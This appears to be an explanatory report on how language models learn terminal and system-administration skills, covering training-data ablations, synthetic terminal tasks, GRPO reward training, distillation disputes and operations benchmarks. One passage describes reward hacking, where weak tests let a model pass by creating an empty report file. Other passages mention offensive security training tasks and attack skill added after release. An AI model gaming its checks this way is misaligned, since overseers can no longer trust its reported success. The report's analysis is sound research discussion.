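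Zhao and colleagues write that the pattern holds across model sizes and designs, but their detailed results only partly support this. The models without standalone code did better in all four additional comparisons on a 500-problem selection from MATH, another competition set, but worse in all four on OlympiadBench. The paper provides decent evidence that standalone code gives no general boost to reasoning, and weaker evidence that it harms difficult mathematics. Some of that harm may reflect the smaller share of mathematics in the full mix.

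The paper credits the reasoning gains in earlier work to mixed material, in which code, explanation and mathematics appear together. However, Code-NL stayed in the training data throughout, so the experiments did not measure the effect of removing it. Zhao and colleagues instead trained a simple classifier to recognise code and used it to pick the most code-like documents in their mathematics data, which were solutions laid out in explicit steps. They replaced part of the ordinary mathematics data with these documents, keeping the total amount the same. Average mathematics scores rose by 17.6%, while programming scores fell by about 1%.

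This is good evidence that visible, ordered steps are useful in mathematics. It doesn't show that forum threads or notebooks have the same effect. The selected documents were also, on average, more than five times as long as those in the comparison set, which might account for some of the gain.

### Two meanings of "code"

A README file, the introductory document in most repositories, explains a program in English and lists the commands that install it. Aryabumi and colleagues counted Markdown files like this as code, along with web pages and configuration files. These markup files made up a fifth of the data in the first stage of their code-first recipe, and more than half of the markup documents were Markdown. Zhao and colleagues put explanatory text with embedded code in Code-NL, which they never removed.

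The starting points also differed. Cohere's text-only models had no training data from GitHub or Stack Exchange, so adding "code" gave them their first large supply of both programs and writing about programs. Zhao's models without standalone code still had plenty of mixed pages. The results could both be correct, because Cohere's experiment measured the effect of adding a broad category to a mix that had little of it, while Zhao's measured the effect of adding bare programs to a mix that already had the explanations.

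Different definitions are probably only part of the answer, because the tests differed too. Aryabumi's reasoning questions were mostly about common sense, reading and elementary science, whereas the largest effects in Zhao's study were in competition mathematics. Code also displaced different data: general text in one study, and a curated collection with its own mathematics section in the other.

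Both studies found that program files teach programming, and that a large share of code leaves less room for general knowledge. Neither establishes which material teaches a model to choose a command for a problem, though mixed pages remain the obvious candidate.

### Scrambling the code

Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, asked which properties of code help. They took existing models with between 0.6 and 8 billion weights and briefly trained each one further on 120,000 worked examples. They damaged or rewrote the code in the examples in different ways and compared the results across 3,331 experiments.

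Some changes affected the code's structure, such as removing all spaces and line breaks. Others affected its meaning, such as replacing every variable name with a meaningless label or moving comments to the wrong places. Structural changes generally hurt performance more, especially in mathematics and programming. Models trained on code with absurd or misleading comments often did nearly as well as models trained on the original.

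The team also had a language model rewrite the code as flowcharts and as pseudocode, which keeps a program's steps but drops the exact syntax. For tasks other than writing code, these versions often worked as well as real code. Numbered steps in plain English generally did worst. These results fit Zhao's finding about ordered steps, but they count somewhat against the idea that explanations are the valuable part of mixed pages.

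But all these models had already been pretrained, presumably on a lot of code. Further training on a small set of examples may bring out skills a model already has, so the experiments can't show where those skills came from. Waheed and colleagues also used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to grade the programs instead of running them, because many of the small models' programs would not run. The examples covered ten programming languages, but not shell.

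### The closest thing to a shell ablation

No known ablation isolates shell skill. Shell scripts made up 1.8% of the programming-language documents in Aryabumi's data, but the team didn't vary that share or test the models on shell commands. Zhao and colleagues didn't test shell skill separately either.

Yu, Wang and colleagues come closest in *BashCoder-R1* (2026). They took Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open-weight coding model, and trained it further on 810 million tokens of Bash and general text, then with worked examples and rewards. They collected 952 automation tasks to test it, 773 of which called for a single line. They checked whether each answer did its job and whether it was robust, meaning free of common weaknesses such as ignoring a failed step.

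Without the extra text, the share of single-line answers that worked fell from 93.0% to 92.4%, a difference of about five tasks. The share that passed every check fell from 90.0% to 77.4%, or about 98 tasks. The extra text mostly improved how carefully commands were written and had almost no effect on whether they worked.

The likely explanation is that Qwen2.5-Coder could already write working Bash. If so, that ability came from its original pretraining, which Yu and colleagues did not change. They tested only the effect of additional shell text, and because that text was part of a mixture, the comparison can't separate the effect of Bash from the effect of more training in general.

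### What each source probably teaches

The table below draws on these results and on the content of the sources. "Measured" means an experiment varied the source and tested the skill. "Inferred" means the source's content makes the link plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it.

| Source | What it probably supplies | For programming in general | For the shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program files and scripts | Syntax and common idioms | Measured, mostly in Python | Inferred |
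| Forum answers | The step from a stated goal to a command | Inferred; tested only as part of a bundle | Inferred |
| Issues and commits | Diagnosis and repair | Inferred; tested only as part of a bundle | Inferred |
| Configuration files | How systems are set up | Inferred; tested only together with other markup | Inferred |
| Manual pages | The meaning of each option | Inferred | Inferred |

The evidence is strongest for **program files**. In Aryabumi's experiments, models trained on more code scored higher on Python, and removing standalone programs from the training data roughly halved the HumanEval score of Zhao's 5-billion-weight model. Shell scripts very likely improve a model's shell syntax in the same way. But a script usually omits the problem it was written to solve, and it rarely includes the output of its commands.

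**Forum answers** supply the missing problem. In March 2025, Yu and colleagues counted 156,721 Stack Overflow posts related to "bash" and 93,046 related to "shell". The inference is fairly strong because a thread already has the form of a request and a reply.

The only direct test of such material is hard to interpret. Aryabumi and colleagues replaced 15% of a code-only model's data with equal parts of Stack Exchange threads, notebooks and GitHub discussions or changes. Reasoning scores rose by 6.3%, while Python scores fell by 9.4%. They attributed the fall to their Python-only tests, since the new material replaced code closer to the test. Scores might have risen on a test that began with a user's vague complaint about a server.

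**Issues and commits** have weaker support, partly because it is unclear what the bundle contains. Aryabumi and colleagues call the GitHub portion commits in one part of the paper and issues in another. Issues would probably teach diagnosis, while commits would probably teach repair. HumanEval tests whether a model can write a new Python function, which requires neither skill, so a model could get much better at both without any change in its score.

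Zhao's results include one relevant test, CodeCriticBench, in which models judge code. Removing standalone programs changed the scores of the 1- and 5-billion-weight models by less than four points, far less than it changed their HumanEval scores. This may be because judging code depends more on written discussion than on program files, but the models may also have been mostly guessing, as their scores of between 50% and 57% might suggest.

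**Configuration files** are the least understood. In Aryabumi's data, the common configuration formats YAML, JSON and TOML made up about 22% of the markup documents, which also included Markdown and web pages. Replacing a fifth of the code with markup raised reasoning scores by 2.8% and lowered Python scores by 15.7%. No test measured whether a model could set up a web server or find the wrong line in a settings file. Zhao's cleaning rules discard files that are less than 30% executable code, which would probably exclude most configuration files.

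**Manual pages** might help with rarer programs, as the NL2Bash team suggested, but again there is no measurement.

At least one developer has acted on similar guesses. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 501 billion weights, designed for coding and agent work among other things. To build training data for terminal use, the company drew on human-written issues, questions with accepted answers, and manual pages. The company evidently expected all three to be useful, but its choice doesn't show how much each one contributed.

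### Why a shell ablation would be hard

The obvious experiment is to train several models, each without one source of data, and test them at the command line. One obstacle is the computing time. The Cohere team used 13,824 chip-hours to train a single model with 2.8 billion weights on 200 billion tokens, so training five such models, one on all the data and four each missing a different source, would take nearly 70,000 chip-hours.

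The models would also be weak. Even at 2.8 billion weights, the half-and-half-then-text recipe scored only about 12% in Python. Such models would fail almost any terminal task with dozens of steps, whatever their training data, so these tasks would not show the differences between them. Single-line requests like those in NL2Bash would suit them better, but would reveal little about recovering from errors.

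Removing the data would be harder still. A researcher can delete every .sh file in an afternoon, but the same commands would remain in documentation, issues and Python programs that call the shell. Zhao's 25% on HumanEval shows that a model can learn a good deal from such leftovers. Anyone who hopes to remove a narrower skill, such as attacking computers, by deleting the files devoted to it faces the same difficulty.

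## 2023 to 2026: training models by letting them run commands

Public repositories mostly hold finished work. A programmer writing a backup script might run it six times, correct a path, install a missing program, and then upload only the version that works, without the earlier versions or their error messages. GitHub issues and forum threads do include errors, but they often omit what people tried between the complaint and the fix. Training on this text therefore gives a model many examples of working commands but far fewer of someone noticing a failure and recovering from it.

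Imitation also gives a model little practice at dealing with the results of its own mistakes. During pretraining, the model predicts each token from text that somebody else wrote. In a terminal, the text before its next command includes its own earlier commands and any errors they caused, and few authors have described that exact situation. Small error rates also compound. If a task takes 30 commands, and a model gets each one right 95% of the time but never recovers from a mistake, it finishes 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, of its attempts. At 99% per command, it would finish 74%.

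In *Endless Terminals*, Gandhi, Garg and colleagues (2026) looked at how a small model fails on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 hand-written terminal tasks. In 39% of the tasks it never solved, the model got stuck repeating the same commands. The ratio of distinct commands to total commands after the first error averaged 0.49 in successful attempts and 0.18 in the failures where the model got stuck.

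A larger model does not always score higher. *CLI-Universe* (2026) reports that Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 scored 2.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with 8 billion weights, 4.0% with 14 billion and 3.4% with 32 billion.

### From InterCode to verifiable rewards

InterCode, which Yang and colleagues released in 2023, tested models on coding by letting them issue commands in Bash, SQL or Python, read the output, and try again. SWE-agent, from 2024, gave a model special commands for searching and editing the files in a repository, so that it could fix bugs reported on GitHub. Both projects improved the test or the harness without changing the weights of the existing models they used.

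A setup that runs a model's commands and checks the results can also be used to train the model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts a task, a program checks the outcome, and the training software makes the tokens of successful attempts more probable. Nobody has to write out the correct commands. If the model mistypes a command, reads the error message, fixes the mistake and completes the task, the training reinforces the recovery along with the rest of the attempt.

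The check usually comes at the end of an attempt, which is a drawback because a successful attempt of 20 commands may include five useless ones that the training software can't identify. The software relies on many attempts to average out their effect.

### GRPO step by step

The best-known method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. Older methods such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) usually train a second network to estimate how well an attempt is going. GRPO compares several attempts at the same task instead:

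1. The training software starts several identical copies of the task, for example eight.
2. The model works on each copy separately. Because it picks tokens partly at random, the attempts differ.
3. A program tests each result and gives it a reward, for example 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
4. The software calculates an advantage for each attempt, which measures how much better or worse it did than the group.
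5. It adjusts the weights to make the model's tokens more probable in attempts with a positive advantage and less probable in the others.

The advantage of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward of that attempt, and the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group. Suppose two of the eight attempts pass. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.43. Each success gets (1 − 0.25)/0.43 ≈ +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.43 ≈ −0.58. If only one attempt passed, it would get +2.65, so a rare success has a stronger effect than a common one.

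The weights should not change too much on the basis of eight attempts. GRPO therefore borrows a limit from PPO and, for each token, maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) · A)

where ρ is the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability when the model made the attempt. The clip function replaces any ρ outside the two bounds with the nearest bound. Gandhi and colleagues, who used PPO, set ε_low to 0.2 and ε_high to 0.28. Take a token that had a probability of 0.10. If it belongs to a successful attempt, the formula stops rewarding further increases once the probability passes 0.128. In a failed attempt, the downward push stops at 0.08. Many versions also subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Gandhi and colleagues left it out because it seemed to hurt performance.

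If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model gets no training signal from the group. A model that solves a task 1% of the time will produce a group with both passes and failures in only about 8% of cases, and it will never produce one on a task it can't solve. The tasks therefore have to match the model's ability.

*SETA* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) eased this problem by giving credit for partial success. An attempt earns the fraction of tests it passes, plus a bonus of 0.2 for passing all of them. With four tests, passing three earns 0.75 and passing all four earns 1.2. This change raised the share of tasks with a useful spread of rewards from 49% to 86%.

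### How to manufacture a terminal task

Bug-fixing tasks take little work to create, because a GitHub issue describes the fault and the fix often comes with tests. Most system administration leaves no such record, so researchers have language models invent the tasks. Each task needs an instruction, a container to work in, a test of the final state, and some evidence that the task is possible.

In Gandhi and colleagues' process, a language model creates each task. A task might require the agent to compress every log above 100 MB in one directory and list the files' names in a report. The model writes the instruction and a private note with the exact file contents and the expected result. It then writes a recipe for the container and a test that checks whether the right logs are in place before the agent starts. If the container fails the test, the model is given the error and tries again,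 up to three rounds. Next it writes the final test, which must fail on the untouched container because otherwise an agent could earn the reward by doing nothing.

Finally, OpenAI's o3 model attempted each task 16 times, and Gandhi and colleagues kept the tasks where at least one attempt passed. This removed about half the candidates and left 3,255 tasks. The filter excludes tasks beyond o3's ability, which matters little for a small model but would limit a strong one.

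Shen and colleagues made practice tasks from human-written material of the kind already used to train models. They collected well-rated answers from Stack Overflow and the Unix & Linux Stack Exchange, data-analysis notebooks, and the command pairs of NL2Bash, then used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to write the tasks from them.

Shen and colleagues required that an agent that does nothing pass none of the tests and that a reference solution pass all of them. Because one agent wrote both the solution and the tests, both could depend on something the instruction never mentions, such as a particular file name, and these checks would miss it. They also had another model examine the tasks that no attempt had solved, and it marked 94 of them, about 2% of the dataset, as badly designed.

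They also adjusted the difficulty of tasks to suit the model being trained, using software that added steps or special cases to easy tasks and removed them from impossible ones. On tasks the software tried to make slightly easier, Qwen3-8B's median pass rate on the tests rose from 6% to 38%. The final dataset has 4,567 tasks, including 1,312 modified ones. System administration is the largest category, at 36%.

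*CLI-Universe* checks its tasks more strictly. One agent writes the tests and another writes the solution, without seeing each other's work. The pipeline keeps a task only if an agent fails it without a hint and succeeds with one. It kept about a third of the candidates.

In *Terminal-World*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) began with agent skills, which are instructions that people write to show an agent how to carry out a workflow. They collected 10,000 skills, kept the best 1,000, and combined some of them into longer jobs. This produced 5,723 environments. Models wrote each environment's files, setup scripts and tests, and other models checked and repaired them up to three times.

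Ivison and colleagues used the largest of the five datasets. They did not test whether the tasks were solvable, since GRPO-style training can discard groups of attempts that all fail. They used a judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to audit the tasks. It marked 76.4% as having tests too weak to enforce a correct solution, and 10.9% as having starting files that gave away the answer. In the log example, a weak test might only check that the report exists. A model could then earn the reward with `touch report.txt`, which creates an empty file, and training would teach it to do that. Ivison and colleagues also used GPT-5.6 Sol to repair the faulty tasks, so both the audit and the repairs depend on its judgement.

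These datasets include security work as well as routine administration. Gandhi and colleagues included security scanning as a category. Ivison and colleagues' security tasks have invented users, one of whom is a "red-team operator crafting an evasion payload", meaning someone hired to attack a system who is writing a program to get past its defences. The training method is the same whether the test checks for a compressed log or a working attack.

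### Terminal-Bench

Most of these projects report their results on Terminal-Bench, which Merrill and colleagues developed. Each task has an instruction, a container and tests. Of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, four are easy, 55 medium and 30 hard. Gandhi and colleagues classify 26 of them as software engineering, the largest group, nine as system administration and eight as security. A single task is worth 1.1 percentage points, so small differences in score mean little.

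The benchmark version matters a great deal. In *CLI-Universe*'s comparison, the open-weight GLM-4.7 beats Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.5 by 48.8% to 47.5% on version 1.0, but loses by 41.0% to 57.8% on version 2.0. Those version 2.0 scores are the highest in the table for an open and a closed model. The next-best closed models are Gemini 3 Pro Preview at 56.9% and GPT-5.2 at 54.0%. The table leaves out several stronger models from 2026, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the open-weight Kimi K3, so its gap of about 17 points is between models of an earlier generation and doesn't show the current gap between open and closed weights.

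The harness and the computer also affect the score. The standard harness, Terminus 2, has the model send raw keystrokes. Ivison and colleagues found that small models had more trouble with this than with a harness that accepts whole commands. They also found that a commercial hosting service installed software faster than their own machines, so fewer attempts ran out of time.

The table below shows how training on manufactured tasks changed models' scores. "Reward" means the model practised and had its results tested. "Transcripts" means it learned to reproduce a stronger model's recorded sessions. The scores come from different harnesses, so the change within a row is more informative than the ranking.

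| Project | Starting model | Training | Terminal-Bench 2.0 before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandhi and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, already trained on 15,000 transcripts | Reward (PPO) | 1.1% | 6.7% |
| Shen and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Reward (GRPO) | about 4% | 12% |
| Shen and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Reward (GRPO) | 40% | 43% |
| Ivison and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | Reward (GRPO variant) | not comparable | 33% |
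| *CLI-Universe* | Qwen3-32B | 6,000 transcripts | 3.4% | 33.4% |
| Cheng and colleagues | 32-billion-weight model | Transcripts from 5,723 tasks | not comparable | 31.5% |

Much of the improvement from reward training is specific to the practice tasks. In Gandhi and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 10.7% to 53.3% on new tasks from the same generator, but only from 2.2% to 3.4% on Terminal-Bench. Shen and colleagues saw some broader effects, with their training raising a small model's score on CompileBench, a separate coding test, from 6.7% to 40%.

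The starting model seems to matter more than the choice of tasks. Ivison and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on 13 datasets with the same method and tested it on version 2.1. Before this training, the model scored 20.5%. Their own dataset raised the score to 29.6%, Gandhi and colleagues' tasks to 28.4%, and Shen and colleagues' to 26.5%, each with a margin of error of nearly two points. A Qwen3 model trained on the Gandhi tasks had scored 6.7% on version 2.0, but with a newer model and a better training setup, the same tasks were nearly the best available. Alibaba had presumably already given Qwen3.5 a lot of similar practice, though the comparison can't confirm it.

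DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rise of three points is similarly modest, equal to fewer than three tasks out of 89. For a strong model, a public collection of a few thousand tasks may add little to the training its developer has already done.

### Learning from a stronger model's transcripts

The last two rows of the table are examples of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. For terminal work, the outputs are transcripts of whole sessions, including the commands, errors and recoveries that finished scripts leave out.

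Cheng and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 work through each of their tasks with guidance from the original human-written skill. They then removed the guidance from the transcripts, so the student model had to learn to produce the steps without it. The transcripts cost an average of $0.17 each, or less than $1,000 in total. They averaged 18,176 tokens each, or about 104 million in total. That is about 0.01% of the trillion tokens used to train StarCoder's base model, yet the student model trained on the transcripts completed nearly a third of the tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

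It isn't clear whether failed sessions are worth keeping in the training data. Cheng and colleagues kept them. *CLI-Universe* found that a model trained on 6,000 successful transcripts scored 33.4%, compared with 28.2% for one trained on the full set of 10,000, which included failures. A successful session can still contain many errors if the agent recovers from them.

Distillation can also mean using a stronger model to supply tasks and tests, as most reward training on manufactured tasks does. For example, Shen and colleagues trained their model on tasks from Claude Opus 4.6. Ivison and colleagues report that reward training still gives strong improvements when a model generates its own tasks.

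### The allegations against Chinese developers

Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid this use.

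Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, which targeted agentic coding and tool use. It attributed over 3.4 million to Moonshot, which targeted coding and computer use, among other things, and just over 150,000, or about 1% of the total, to DeepSeek. Anthropic also said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

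Anthropic also described two uses for the outputs: training directly on the responses, and producing tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning. Both match the published methods above. It based the attributions on network addresses, account data and information from other companies but did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders have to trust much of its account. It also competes with the companies it accused and supports restrictions on selling them advanced chips.

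In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, claimed that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3, its open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights. Ryan Greenblatt of the research organisation Redwood Research found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*.

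That is suggestive, but a model could also pick up the habit from Claude conversations posted online. ASCII.jp's *中国AI「Kimi K3」、Fableを蒸留？* (2026) dates Fable's release to 1 July and K3's preview to 16 July, and reports doubt that 15 days was enough for large-scale distillation. This argument depends on those dates being right and assumes that Moonshot had no earlier access to Fable. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026), in the South China Morning Post, cites researchers who pointed to the lack of evidence, and some of them also pointed to K3's technical innovations.

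The most detailed public accusation came on 8 September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies extracted billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. They repeat the claim about Fable and K3, and say StepFun used Claude and GPT models to improve coding and agentic functions. They also say Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) describes Z.AI's distillation as an effort to develop step-by-step reasoning.

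Some details are odd. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after R1. DeepSeek published later versions of its models, so the agencies may have combined several periods, but as written the passage can't be right about the original R1. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models.

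The agencies' token volumes are at least large enough to matter, since a billion tokens would be almost ten times the amount in Cheng and colleagues' transcripts. But that experiment started from a small model with little terminal skill, so it can't show how much of a frontier model's ability comes from distillation. The agencies published no experiment that would separate the effect of distillation from that of the companies' own work.

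China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day. It called the accusations baseless and distillation a neutral, common technique, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). It also accused the United States of a double standard, saying that American companies' own reports show that they distil Chinese models, and objected to terms of use that exclude whole regions. The statement did not address the fraudulent accounts or any of the individual claims. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

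In November, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China found in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Their investigation drew on the September advisory among other sources, so it is only partly independent confirmation. The report also says that Anysphere, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, built its main model on one from Moonshot, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. American developers evidently benefit from Chinese models too, although building on published weights is different from collecting a closed model's outputs through false accounts.

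Large unauthorised distillation campaigns probably took place, since Anthropic could see the traffic on its own service and described it in some detail. The evidence that distillation explains most of the Chinese developers' progress is much weaker.

Permission also matters less for terminal skill than it once did. *CLI-Universe* and *Terminal-World* used the open-weight models Kimi-K2.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 as teachers. Someone who wants transcripts of competent terminal sessions can download a teacher and run it privately, without risking an account ban.

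### Does reward training add skills or bring them out?

If a model could do almost nothing in a terminal before reward training and completes a third of the tasks afterwards, the training may have taught it something new or made it use what it already knew more reliably.

Yue, Chen and colleagues argued for the second explanation in a 2025 paper, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared models before and after reward training using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem. With many attempts, often hundreds, the original models caught up and then solved more than the trained ones.

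An invented example shows how this can happen. Before training, a model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 2%. Training raises A to 90% but lowers B to zero, so the average success rate on a single attempt rises from 11% to 45%. With 256 attempts, however, the original model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model solves only A.

Yue and colleagues concluded that the original model could already reach most of the correct solutions the trained models produced. They found that distillation, by contrast, could give a model new ways of solving problems. The way GRPO works supports part of their case. If every attempt in a group fails, the advantages are zero, so GRPO can reinforce a success only after the model produces one.

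The first of two main replies came from Wen and colleagues (2025), who pointed out that a model can reach the right answer to a mathematics problem through bad reasoning, and that hundreds of attempts give it many chances to be lucky. When they counted only answers with correct reasoning, the trained models kept their lead. This objection is weaker for programs and terminal tasks, at least where the tests are good, because it is hard to complete a task such as configuring a web server by luck. But with the weak tests that Ivison and colleagues found, lucky passes would be common there too.

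Liu and colleagues (2025) suggested that the earlier experiments had stopped too soon. They used their method, ProRL, to train a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on a wider range of problems. The trained model solved some problems that the original model failed on every attempt. However, the original was given only several hundred attempts, so it may still have had a small chance of solving them.

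The terminal experiments do not settle whether this training narrows a model's range. Shen and colleagues' training raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's pass@5 from 54% to 58% along with its single-attempt score, so it did not narrow the model's range at five attempts. But the effect Yue and colleagues described typically appears with far more attempts, and nobody in these projects seems to have tested that many.

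The two explanations also become harder to tell apart on long tasks. A model that chooses each of 30 commands correctly 70% of the time and never recovers from an error would finish about one attempt in 44,000. If training raised its accuracy per command to 95%, it would finish about one in five. The model already knew every command, so one could say that training only brought out an existing skill, but for the owner of the server, the model can now do a job that it previously couldn't. The most plausible reading is that pretraining supplies most of the knowledge of commands, while practice mainly supplies reliability, checking and recovery. Distillation can supply some of each.

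Anyone who holds a model's weights can do either kind of training. If practice mostly brings out abilities the model gained in pretraining, a developer can't make it safe to release by leaving out the terminal training, because someone else can add it. Gandhi and colleagues trained their two smaller models on four graphics chips in about two days. Ivison and colleagues estimate that the sandboxes for one training run of their 9-billion-weight model would cost about $3,150 on a commercial service. They have published the code, the tasks and the finished models. Training a model the size of Kimi K3 would cost far more, but its weights already reflect whatever practice Moonshot gave it.

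If reward training can add new skills, a test of the original model is even weaker evidence of what it might later do. Either way, a developer who measures a model's attack skill before release needs to measure it after further training too, with many attempts per task. Someone who runs the model privately can make as many attempts as they can pay for, and an attacker breaking into a computer can often tell reliably whether an attempt worked, because a successful exploit gives them access to the machine.

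## From writing programs to administering systems

A programmer usually produces files, and a test suite can show whether the program in them works. An administrator maintains machines that other people are already using, which includes installing and configuring software, managing accounts, reading logs, restoring failed services, and connecting machines over a network.

A coding model has had much more practice at some of these jobs than at others. Installation is probably the most familiar, because most repositories include instructions for it and an agent often has to install several packages before it can run a program's tests. Configuration files are text in standard formats, and error logs appear in GitHub issues and forum threads. The model gets less practice managing accounts and networks, because a manufactured terminal task typically runs in a container that the agent has to itself,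 with no other users to lock out and often no second machine to connect to. Restoring a service resembles debugging, except that customers may be trying to use the program while the agent repairs it.

### Tasks from real terminal sessions

Chu and colleagues built the 1,530 tasks in TerminalWorld from shared terminal recordings. The tasks include 350 in scripting, 212 in building and testing software, 191 in system administration, 184 in running containers and 126 in security.

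For each recording, a language model inferred what the person was trying to achieve and wrote an instruction that described the end state without naming any commands. It also reduced the session to a clean script to serve as the reference solution. An agent then built a container and ran the script in it, fixing the container whenever the script failed. This worked for 5,035 recordings. The agent then wrote tests of the end state, mostly checks on files. As in Shen and colleagues' process, all the tests had to pass after the reference solution and fail in an untouched container. At least one also had to fail after an incomplete version of the script, to catch tests that would accept a half-finished job.

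Grading depends only on the end state, so a model can reach it with different commands from the human's. In successful attempts, the median Jaccard similarity between the two sets of commands was 21.4%.

On the 200 tasks the researchers checked by hand, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 62.5%. Two open-weight models, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.1, came next with 57.5% and 57.0%, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. All eight models tested date from May 2026 or earlier, so newer models would probably do better.

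The average pass rate was 87.5% for setting up a programming environment and 78.1% for building and testing software, but 39.3% for debugging and testing, 39.1% for scripting and 28.1% for performance tuning. Scripting is about as close to ordinary programming as terminal work gets, so closeness to programming doesn't explain these scores. Some categories also have very few tasks. Claude Opus 4.7's 83.3% on cloud infrastructure seems to mean it passed five tasks out of six.

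Unfamiliar tools account for some of the failures. In 55.3% of failed attempts, the model never tried a specialised program that the reference solution used. One task called for a file in DjVu, a format for scanned documents. An agent spent 56 turns assembling the file's bytes by hand, although the container already had two programs that could create it. Lin and colleagues had similar trouble with rare programs in 2018.

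Scores on TerminalWorld correlated only weakly with those on Terminal-Bench (0.20). Chu and colleagues conclude that Terminal-Bench misses skills that real work requires. They may be right, but eight models are too few to establish it. The usual 95% confidence interval for this correlation runs from about −0.6 to 0.8. The researchers also took the Terminal-Bench scores from official reports, which may have used different harnesses.

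### Repairing services while they run

A large website often consists of dozens of small programs in containers. Kubernetes, the most widely used system for managing containers, spreads them across machines and restarts the ones that crash. When something fails, the engineers on duty have to use alerts, logs and measurements to work out which program is at fault.

*AIOpsLab* (2025) sets 48 problems of this kind at four levels: noticing a fault, locating it, explaining its cause and repairing it. A repair passes if every service in the application is up afterwards. The best agent in the original tests scored 59.3% across all levels. In *AOI* (2026), which uses an enlarged set of 86 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 57.0% overall, with 76.9% on repairs but only 15.4% on finding root causes. The two totals come from different sets of problems, so comparing them doesn't show whether models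 have improved. The gap between the repair and root-cause scores is more informative. An agent can sometimes get a service running again, for example by restarting it, without finding out what went wrong.

Knowing the cause of a problem doesn't guarantee a repair. On the 90 live problems in *SREGym* (2026), a correct diagnosis led to a successful repair between 68% and 89% of the time.

Jha, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *ITBench*, covered a wider range of work. Their first version has 42 incidents based on failures in IBM's own online products, 50 compliance tasks, in which the agent checks whether systems follow security rules, and two tasks on cloud spending. They describe the agent's situation with three equations:

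sₜ = g(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

oₜ = h(sₜ)

aₜ = f(oₜ | earlier observations and actions)

Here, s is the true state of the system, o is what the agent can observe of it, and a is the agent's next action. When an agent works on a small program, o can include all the source code, but for a running service, o is a selection of measurements and log lines, and the agent has to guess the rest.

GPT-4o, the strongest of the four models on incidents, repaired 11.4% of them overall but only 2.9% when it had no traces, which are records of a request's path through the services. It repaired 21% of the easy incidents and none of the hard ones. Results also varied between runs. In ten runs on one incident, GPT-4o repaired it five times.

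An ITBench repair counts as successful if the alert that started the incident clears. The paper's headline figure for incidents, 13.8%, is GPT-4o's rate of correct diagnosis, not repair. The peer-reviewed version of *ITBench*, which has 102 scenarios, reports 11.4%, the same as the repair rate in the first version.

The newer ITBench scores come from a different test, *ITBench-AA* (2026), by IBM and Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It tests only diagnosis, using recorded data from 59 incidents. The model searches the records through a shell and names the components responsible. If it misses any true cause, it scores zero for that incident. Otherwise, its score is the fraction of the components it named that were true causes, so naming the one true cause and two other components scores a third. In May 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 47%, and the best open-weight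 model, GLM-5.1, scored 40%. GPT-5.6 Sol leads a later Artificial Analysis list with 56.2%.

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla et al., 2026) checks live repairs more strictly. Its 20 tasks use an online shop, a business-management system and a workplace chat service, and simulated customers send requests throughout. The agent has an hour. After it stops, the test software measures speed and errors for another three minutes. It also restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again, and checks that the agent left protected data intact and changed only what the task allowed.

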